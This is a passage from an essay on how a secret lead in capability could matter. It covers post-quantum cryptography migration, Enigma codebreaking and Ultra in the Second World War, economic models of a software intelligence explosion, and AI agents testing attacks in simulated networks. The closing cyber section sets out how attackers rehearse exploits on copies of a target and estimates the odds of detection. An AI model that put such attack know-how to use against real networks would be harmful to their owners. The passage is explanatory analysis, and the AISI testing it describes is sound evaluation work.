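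The general remedy is crypto-agility, which means that an organisation knows where it uses each algorithm and can swap one for another without rebuilding the system around it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. NIST had planned for this kind of trouble by including a fallback that does not use lattices, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, as its third standard of 2024, as FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* explained. Fallback options are weaker for agreeing on keys. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that lattice methods had "no obvious replacement" if they proved insecure. NIST did choose a backup based on error-correcting codes in 2025, but people have far less experience of using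 it.

All the official advice is to keep moving to the new standards. Stopping would leave people on RSA and similar systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. US federal agencies have three main deadlines, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* takes from a White House budget office memo of June 2026:

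- By the end of 2030, the most valuable and sensitive systems must use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys.
- By the end of 2031, the same systems must use post-quantum signatures.
- By 2035, the remaining systems should have moved, so far as risk and the products on sale allow.

The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order moved the whole federal deadline up from 2035 to 2030, which is inconsistent with the memo. National security systems have a stricter timetable. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older equipment that cannot must be phased out by 2030.

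Post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human internet traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, according to a company figure quoted in Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Browser makers can change a cipher for a billion people with a software update, but other equipment is much harder to fix. Many devices check their own basic software with a signature method built into the hardware, and replacing that method can mean replacing the device, as the NSA warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

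The slowness of this migration is the best argument that a lead in cryptanalysis could matter. Claude needed 60 hours to weaken HAWK, while the US government has given itself until 2035 to finish replacing ciphers known since 1994 to be vulnerable to quantum computers. An emergency would speed up the migration, but probably not to 60 hours. If someone secretly found a practical attack on RSA that ran on ordinary computers, many of the targets would still be vulnerable months after the victims found out.

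Migration does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. This favours whoever has the largest archive of intercepted traffic, which is more likely to be an intelligence agency than an AI company. The value of an archive also depends on how long its secrets stay important. A diplomatic cable from 2026 may be worth little by the time anyone can read it, while the design of a weapon or the name of an agent could still be worth a great deal.

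## Codebreaking in the Second World War

The Second World War is a better guide to the practical value of a secret lead in mathematics than the attacks that AI found in 2026, none of which has let anybody read an enemy's messages. Britain, and later the United States, read much of Germany's military radio traffic for years, and the Germans never found out. Most of the resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, came from Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London where the British codebreakers worked.

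### How Rejewski reconstructed Enigma

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine about the size of a portable typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped some pairs of letters, then through three rotors with irregular wiring to a reflector. The reflector sent the current back by another route to light a lamp under the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every key press, so the substitution kept changing. Because of the reflector, if A became X at some setting, X became A at the same setting, so the receiver could decipher a message by typing it into a machine set the same way.

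The rotors could be set in six orders and 17,576 positions, giving 105,456 combinations. The plugboard's six cables multiplied that by about 100 billion.

Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, began work on the machine in the autumn of 1932. He exploited a mistake in German procedure. All operators started the day with their rotors in the same position. For each message an operator chose three letters of his own, typed them twice in case of bad reception, and moved the rotors to those letters before typing the message. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, explains what he did with this:

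1. Suppose three messages begin dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Their first and fourth letters link d to v, v to p, and p to f. With about 80 messages from one day, such chains include the whole alphabet and close into loops. In one example the loops had lengths 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1.
2. Call the machine's substitution at the first letter A and at the fourth letter D. Each consists of thirteen swaps, thanks to the reflector. The loops belong to the combined substitution AD, and Rejewski proved that they must come in pairs of equal length. The proof also shows how to list every A and D that could have produced them. The same works for the second and fifth letters, and for the third and sixth. Together these left thousands of possibilities.
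3. Many operators chose lazy keys such as aaa. Guessing which enciphered group stood for aaa left one consistent answer, so Rejewski now knew all six substitutions.
4. He then wrote each substitution in terms of the machine's parts. The first was A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹, where S is the plugboard, N the right-hand rotor, Q everything beyond it, and P a turn of one place. That gave six equations with three unknowns, and he did not know whether anyone could solve them without more information.

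The extra information came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher office who, according to *The Polish Codebreakers*, had been selling documents to French intelligence since 1931. In December 1932 the French passed on tables of daily settings for September and October, from which Rejewski learned what S was. He then solved the equations for the wiring of the right-hand rotor. The Germans changed the rotor order every quarter, so the two months had different rotors on the right. He recovered both in the same way, then worked out the rest of the wiring.

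Rejewski also needed a lucky guess. He had assumed that the wires from the keyboard reached the rotors in keyboard order, as on the commercial Enigma, and lost so much time over this that the bureau nearly dropped the project. Then he tried alphabetical order, which was right. When British codebreakers met the Poles in July 1939, their first question was about this wiring.

*The Polish Codebreakers* treats the stolen tables as only a starting point for the algebra, whereas Rejewski, in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, calls them "the decisive factor". He knew of a method that did not need them, but it required a great deal of work and two days with matching rotor settings, which might turn up once in several hundred days.

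### Machines to search for the settings

The Poles knew the wiring but still had to find each day's settings. Rejewski noticed that the plugboard changes the letters in the loops but not their lengths, so a codebreaker could ignore the plugboard's 100 billion arrangements and search only the 105,456 rotor settings. The Poles built a device to record the loop lengths for every rotor setting. The catalogue took more than a year to compile, but finding a day's key then took 10 to 15 minutes. Early in 1938 they were reading about 75% of the Enigma messages they intercepted.

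The Germans kept damaging this lead without knowing it existed. They changed the reflector in November 1937, so the Poles had to start the catalogue again. In September 1938 they stopped using a common starting position, which made the catalogue useless for most traffic. That December they increased the choice of rotors from three to five, raising the number of possible orders from 6 to 60. In July 1939 the Poles gave everything they had to Britain and France.

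The British relied on the bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed in 1939 and Gordon Welchman improved. Codebreakers began with a crib, a guess at the text of part of a message. The bombe ran through the rotor positions and stopped wherever the crib led to no contradiction. Staff then checked whether that setting produced readable German. Each trial was quick, but there were a great many, and factories had to build the bombes. The American Mathematical Society's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* contrasts the tiny group of 1932 with the thousands who later intercepted, deciphered and interpreted the traffic.

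### The Atlantic, with and without decrypts

Britain depended on merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoys. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed Germany's submarines, the U-boats, by radio from the shore, so anyone who could read his orders could send convoys around the waiting submarines. The German navy used a version of Enigma that was harder to break, with three rotors chosen from eight. Bletchley began to read it regularly only after the Royal Navy captured U-110 in May 1941, along with its Enigma machine and instructions. The Royal Navy took more codebooks from a German weather ship in June.

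On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats moved to a new cipher and a machine with a fourth rotor. The extra rotor multiplied the positions to search by 26, and Bletchley could not read the U-boats' messages for ten months.

Bletchley's codebreakers began to regain access to U-boat messages after 30 October 1942, when British warships forced U-559 to the surface in the Mediterranean. Three men from the destroyer HMS *Petard* got codebooks out of the sinking submarine, and two of them drowned. One book contained the code that U-boats used to shorten weather reports. German shore stations rebroadcast those reports in a cipher that Bletchley could already read, so the codebreakers could work out cribs, the probable text of the U-boats' encrypted reports. For weather reports, the crews also set the fourth rotor so that the Enigma machine worked like the older three-rotor model, which meant the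 existing bombes could be used. The codebreakers then had to try only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read the day's other messages. They were reading the U-boat messages again by mid-December.

The monthly averages for 1941 below come from Harry Hinsley's *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). The later figures continue the same British count of ships lost to submarines in all oceans.

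| Period | Reading of Atlantic U-boat messages | Tons sunk per month |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 1941 | None until about June | 282,000 |
| July–December 1941 | Within about two days | 120,000 |
| February–November 1942 | None | 561,000 |
| December 1942–February 1943 | Restored, with varying delays | 298,000 |
| March 1943 | Lost for about ten days | 627,000 |
| April–May 1943 | Restored, with varying delays | 296,000 |
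| September–December 1943 | Increasingly prompt | 92,000 |

Codebreaking does not explain the whole pattern. In late 1941 Germany moved a third of its operational U-boats to the Mediterranean. Hinsley credits Ultra with this move too, because decrypts had helped the British sink the supply ships that the U-boats went to protect. In early 1942 the U-boats were hunting off the American coast, where they needed few radio orders, so the blackout made little difference until July.

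The naval historian Jürgen Rohwer gives a better comparison in Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977), *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*. He calculated the share of North Atlantic convoys that U-boats found. It was 4% in the summer of 1941, when Bletchley read the orders at once, and 18% later that year, when decrypts came slightly late. It rose to 34% in the second half of 1942, when there were no decrypts and not many more U-boats on the route. In January 1943 it fell to 20%, although the number of U-boats had risen to about 40.

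By March 1943 there were so many U-boats that convoys often could not avoid them. Bletchley also again could not read their messages for about ten days. The change in March was a new weather codebook. Rohwer blamed the arrival of the fourth rotor, but that had come a year earlier. In the first twenty days of the month, four eastbound convoys lost 40 of their 202 ships.

Two months later Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic. By then long-range aircraft covered the middle of the ocean, escorts had better radar and equipment for locating U-boats from their radio signals, and small aircraft carriers sailed with groups of warships to hunt the submarines. Hinsley credits Ultra alone with the success in routing convoys away from danger, but calls it only one factor in the offensive that defeated the U-boats.

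### The price of keeping the secret

Using any decrypt could alert the Germans, who might then change their ciphers. Kenneth Knowles, who ran American U-boat intelligence in the Atlantic, recalled that only three people at his headquarters handled decrypts. The Americans never attacked on the evidence of a decrypt without a radio bearing or a sighting as cover.

Sometimes the cover story was weak. Knowles once sent forces to a remote part of the South Atlantic where a U-boat tanker was refuelling others, with only a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial bearing to explain it. They sank the tanker and two more U-boats. His British counterpart, Rodger Winn, signalled "Too true to be good". The commander of a surviving U-boat questioned the cipher's security, but the German high command trusted it. Dönitz had his own suspicions, though in his war diary he attributed most of the Allies' knowledge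 to airborne radar, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

Acting on a decrypt is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the chance of revealing that the code has been broken, multiplied by the remaining value of that secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the secret would save another million tons of shipping and an attack carries a 1% risk of exposing it. The attack must then save more than 10,000 tons, or two or three ships of the time.

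Bolder use makes sense as V falls. Knowles feared that Germany would soon have faster U-boats and radios that could send a message in about ten seconds, which would have greatly reduced interception. He thought the Americans were more daring with Ultra than the British, who had more to lose.

### The Germans were reading too

German naval codebreakers were also reading Allied convoy signals for part of this period. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, they read the main convoy cipher throughout 1942, including 80% of its messages in December. British precautions then stopped them from reading it until February. Rohwer estimates that only 6–10% of their decrypts arrived in time to use. Even so, their success probably helps to explain why U-boats found so many convoys in 1942, which makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to the loss of Enigma.

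In February 1943 both sides were redirecting their forces based on decrypts of each other's messages. The Germans read the position of convoy ON 166 and moved a line of U-boats to meet it. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read that order, and the convoy turned south. The Germans then read its new position and sent four more U-boats. The codebreakers read that order too, but too late. Over six days the U-boats sank 15 ships, and two U-boats were lost.

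The Allies' lead in reading German messages had not protected their own, but it helped them confirm the leak when they decrypted a German signal that quoted German radio intelligence. They changed their ciphers in June 1943.

### How much shorter was the war?

Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence. He rejected the claim that Ultra won the war, since by December 1941 the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany. He thought it had shortened the war, and in his 1992 lecture he reasoned as follows:

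- Without Ultra, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, delaying the reopening of the Mediterranean by at least a year.
- The Allies would eventually have beaten the U-boats by building ships and sinking submarines, but not in time to invade France in 1944.
- The Normandy landings had such narrow margins that they would have been impracticable, or failed, without Ultra. The Allies had located all 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered.
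- By 1945 Germany would have had missiles, jets, new U-boats and finished coastal defences, so the invasion might have had to wait until 1946.

Hinsley often estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by perhaps two years and certainly one, according to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*. The official history's estimate was two to four years, according to the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*.

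John Ferris, the authorised historian of Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, told the BBC that the codebreakers hastened victory, though not necessarily by as much as some have estimated. Bell (2001), in a review of *Decoding History*, writes that historians who rushed to include Ultra after its disclosure in 1974 often inflated its importance. The naval historian Clay Blair thought the U-boat threat was exaggerated. He calculated that over 99% of ships in transatlantic convoys arrived safely, which the Naval Historical Society of Australia contrasts with Hinsley's view. Blair also called it a myth that decrypts had wiped out the U-boat tankers in 1943, according to *WWII Myths* (2012). Rohwer, however, ranked Ultra first among the causes of the turn in the Battle of the Atlantic in spring 1943.

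Blair's average does not show the worst weeks, such as those of March 1943. But Hinsley's longer estimates of the delay are hard to defend because the United States had the atomic bomb ready by August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Rohwer thought a longer war might have ended with an atomic bomb on Berlin. Hinsley declined to guess, and left open what the Soviet army would have done. If either the bomb or the Soviet army would have ended the war in 1945 or early 1946 without Ultra, then Ultra saved months rather than years, though that would still have been an enormous gain.

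### What the armed forces had to do

Ferris said in a CNN interview, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, that intelligence can't win a war on its own because "you have to have force." In Norway in 1940, the British had plenty of decrypts but no secure way of getting them to commanders. In May 1941, they knew the full German plan for attacking Crete and inflicted heavy losses on the Germans, but still lost the island. Decrypts also gave warning of the U-boat attack on American coastal shipping in 1942, but the US Navy did not yet have a centre that could use such information.

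North Africa is the clearest example of turning intelligence into military results. Bletchley read messages about the ships supplying Rommel, but aircraft and warships had to sink them, many operating from Malta. When German air power neutralised the island early in 1942, the British could do little with the messages Bletchley was still reading. After convoys had resupplied Malta, British forces sank a third of Rommel's cargo in the second half of August and 45% in October. Even Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less at the battle of Alamein that autumn than the British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

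The lead did not carry over to the Soviet Union either. During the Cold War, GCHQ could not read Soviet strategic communications as Bletchley had read Germany's, and had to learn what it could from traffic patterns.

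## AI research on a fixed stock of computers

A lead in AI research could spread much further than the codebreakers' lead, which was limited to the ciphers they had broken. Whoever has the better AI can use it on ciphers, networks, war plans or propaganda, and also to build the next AI. That last use, which Bostrom calls intelligence amplification, needs computers but no laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of computers would hold up AI research the way a shortage of accelerators holds up physics.

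### What an AI experiment is

Much of AI research consists of training models to see what happens. Suppose a researcher has an idea for making a language model learn faster. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether such an idea will work, so this one trains two otherwise identical models on the same text, one with the new idea and one without, and compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. A developer's research compute is the computing power it uses for tests like this rather than for serving customers.

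These tests use a great deal of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the final training runs of the models it released took only 10%.

So AI research does have an instrument, which is the computer chip. Nobody has to invent it, and a company that wants more chips for research can rent them or take them away from serving its customers. Unlike a particle accelerator, the same chips can also run the AI systems that think up the experiments. But the world's stock of chips is close to fixed over a few months, because enlarging it takes factories and data centres. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better hardware typically takes years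 of manufacturing and construction.

How much research a fixed stock of computers can support depends on how small the experiments can be. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so researchers already try ideas on small models and extrapolate, with some success. If a run with a thousandth of the computing power gave a reliable answer, a company could test a thousand ideas with the computing power needed for one full-sized run.

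Results from small training runs can be misleading, however. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in large runs but fairly small gains in small runs, so someone who had tried it only on small models might have dropped it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms improved training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale.

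They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to a million adds nothing, because there aren't enough computers to use the better algorithms. The real relationship is surely less extreme. Researchers may also have found ideas that suit large models only because models kept getting larger, and they might find other ideas if that growth stopped.

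### Whether the loop speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, makes the case that AI could advance rapidly without new hardware. It supposes that AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers and that nobody adds any computers. Better algorithms let the same computers run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which then find better algorithms. If each round takes less time than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion. However, the easy improvements are found first, so each round takes more work.

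Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how the two forces compete. A single AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers. Four AIs then need four and a half months to write the eighteen papers for the following doubling, so progress keeps slowing.

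Now suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes four and a half papers and a little over a month. The intervals shrink so quickly that an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would stop a real explosion before then, though nobody knows how soon.

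The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling of software takes m times as much work as the last, then r = 1 / log₂ m. In the fizzle scenario, m = 3 and r = 0.63, while in the explosion scenario, m = 1.5 and r = 1.71. Software progress keeps a constant pace when r = 1 and accelerates when r is above 1.

Software progress can be fast even if it fizzles. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

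Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research, based on historical data. Averaging the three, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half than it is now.

The group acknowledges that its estimates are shaky. For language models the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but for the other two branches it extends well below 1. Counting the people who publish papers is a rough way to measure research effort. Computing power also grew enormously over the period, so gains attributed to ideas may have come partly from chips.

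That last problem could be decisive. In a later article, Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing. That would halve r from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.6 to 0.95, which is entirely below 1. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

### How much thinking can replace computers

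The returns parameter counts thinkers and leaves out the experiments they want to run. To include both, economists use a production function, a formula for what comes out of a given mix of inputs. Let L be the amount of thinking, K the research compute and Y the pace of software progress:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on thinking, and ρ sets how easily thinking can substitute for compute. The usual measure of that ease is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). When the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can always make up for a lack of computers, but when it is below 1, ρ is negative and the fixed stock of computers limits research output.

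With α = 0.5, K fixed at 1 and ρ negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −1 this limit is 2, so unlimited thinking would only double the pace. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 10,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
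| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 100 | no ceiling |

A ten-thousandfold increase in thinking is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, if AI reached expert level without needing more computing power to run. The group allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

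The four rows hardly differ at ten times the thinking. A company starting to automate its research could therefore see a substantial speed-up and learn very little about how large it could eventually become.

Estimates from other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. The research group Epoch AI used one of them, an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that such figures are a poor guide to AI. They come from factories where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, and an explosion would change it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods, industries reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, which weakens the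 bottleneck, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in weeks.

He also thinks the ceilings are too low to believe. Researchers with unlimited help could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the hopeless ones early and tune every part of the software, while a washing-machine factory has no comparable options. He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would constrain progress late rather than early. He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware.

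A reader of Davidson's post made a more basic objection to the formula. The reader imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than everybody else. Someone there could set Bob's output at 1, apply the same formula, and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob, yet real AI companies already far outpace him. The ceiling depends on the starting point, and nothing guarantees that thinking and computing are in balance today, as the example assumes. I find this objection hard to answer. It is a reason to distrust the formula's ceilings, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

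### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of computing, and the amount of research compute. They then asked how far companies shifted from people towards computers as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

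In the first model, only the raw quantity of computing matters. The elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is 2.58, so thinking easily replaces compute and an explosion is possible if r exceeds 1.

The second model counts how many near-frontier experiments, or runs close in size to the company's largest models, its research compute could support. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

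The models give different results because the price of computing fell while the size of an experiment grew. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if computing could replace researchers. But the largest AI models grew so fast that a single experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they had no substitute for them.

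The choice between the models therefore depends on whether researchers must test ideas near full scale. Davidson argues that they need not. Over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the amount of thinking grew ten-thousandfold while computing stayed fixed.

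The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the other side of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

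Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which imposes no ceiling, might not be enough. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the product of r and the weight on thinking would then have to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If a third is the right weight, an r of 1.9 gives a product of only 0.63.

### Two calculations from autumn 2026

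In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking how much each improvement in AI helps researchers. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and mid-2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

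The threshold holds only if r equals 1. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold would drop to about 8%, below the engineers' 9%.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more and more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

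For capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the task length at which models fail half the time. Given Tadepalli's estimate of how task lengths vary, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error that include values below 1 for both. In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, 49% led to an explosion.

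Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which accounts for the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Its more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Companies could narrow the uncertainty about efficiency by publishing better figures.

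### The dispute over data

Models learn from data, and the supply of human writing is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Some researchers go further and argue that most of the gains credited to better algorithms come from better data. If so, AI researchers confined to a data centre might run short of data while they still had ideas to test.

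Forethought's article on data argues that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so an explosion need not use ever more text. It treats two other problems as more serious. First, companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but no expert can demonstrate skills beyond the human level. Second, a model understands the transformer partly because people have written about it so often. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no textbooks, tutorials or working code to learn from.

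Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, since AI could generate its own examples, though this would take extra time. If every step in the toy model took 50% longer, the intervals would still shrink, to 3 months, 2.25 months, 1.7 months and so on, and would add up to twelve months instead of eight. This holds only if the percentage slowdown stays about the same from one step to the next. Forethought gives reasons to expect that, but nobody has yet observed an AI learning from a field it had invented.

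In AI research, a program can check many results by running and timing new code or by testing a new model. Chan and colleagues think biology and similar fields may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

### What the laboratories measure

The companies have much better information about this than outsiders, and they publish some of it. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The best result was a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. This is impressive, but speed is easy to measure and the task is small. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such gains can run out. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

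AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so Anthropic also divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each. The share that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. It has published only the totals, as Tadepalli points out, so outsiders cannot check which tasks count.

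Doing 26% of a job instantly makes the whole job only 1.35 times faster if the rest takes as long as before. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain could be larger, but Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows that OpenAI values the systems' work, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up its research. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

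### What a lead in AI software would give its holder

If r is above 1, a small lead can become a large one. In one version of Forethought's toy model, a company that starts two months before a rival has doubled its efficiency nine times after seven and a half months, while the rival has doubled its own four times. The leader can then run 32 times as many AI researchers as the rival on the same hardware. In the version where progress fizzles out, both have doubled their efficiency twice by then, and the leader has almost no advantage. Bostrom's reply to those who expect rivals to keep up therefore depends on r, which nobody has measured well.

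The toy model leaves out some things the follower can do. It might steal the leader's AI model or buy more computers. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, so a rival state might threaten to attack the leader's before the gap opened. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of an intelligence explosion could encourage such threats.

If the leader still gets an intelligence explosion, the gains would probably come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and expect it sooner than a broad one. It would help codebreakers greatly and should help hackers too.

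Outside AI research, the leader would begin with far more intelligence than experience. Forethought expects that AI built to excel at AI research would at first lack data on how to do most other jobs. An AI could be a superhuman programmer without knowing how a particular general reacts under pressure, or which message will move voters in a particular town. Forethought thinks an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could collect the data it needed within a few months. That may be right for office work, where companies can record what their staff do. But an enemy will not provide such records, and months of practice on real people would give them time to notice.

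Better software would also not give the leader missiles, factories or an army, and the leader would still have to build and test any weapon it designed. Chan and colleagues nonetheless think a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Their example is cyberspace, where weapons are software.

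## Cyber operations: AI agents in simulated and real networks

Cyberattacks are cheaper to practise than almost any other kind of attack. Most of the software that governments and companies depend on is for sale or free to download, so an attacker can install the same product on a spare computer and try to break into it. If the attempt crashes the program, the attacker can restore a saved copy and try again seconds later. The attacker can also run thousands of copies at once without the target knowing. The result is usually clear, because the attacker can check whether their commands ran on the machine.

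In these trials, AI agents look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its makers never intended. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an exploit, and the maker's correction is a patch. A vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. If one actor's AI found zero-days much faster than anyone else's, that actor would have a way into a great many networks, found using only computers.

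### What a copy leaves out

An attacker can test attacks on a copy of a product but can seldom copy a target's whole installation. Two companies that run the same e-mail server have different passwords, permissions and connections to other machines, and many real break-ins depend on a mistake that one administrator made on one network. The attacker usually has to explore the target to find such a mistake, and cannot reset a real network after a clumsy attempt.

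Defenders may also be watching a real network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each step has an independent 1% chance of alerting them. The attacker then finishes unnoticed 72% of the time (0.99^32). If the chance per step is 5%, that falls to 19%, and at 10% it falls to 3%. A failed attempt on the real network may also lose the attacker the way in, because defenders who notice the attempt can close that route and look for others like it, whereas a failed attempt on a copy of the network only uses a little computing.

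The target also changes. Its owner may install a patch the night before the attack, for unrelated reasons, and an exploit that worked on every copy of the target then fails.

Defenders avoid most of these problems because they can test the real network. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described how its engineers had used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. An outsider with the same models could have examined much less of the platform.

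### A company network with no defenders

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or AI agents can rehearse an attack and then reset the network. An agent is a language model that can use software tools and work through a long task by itself. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database.

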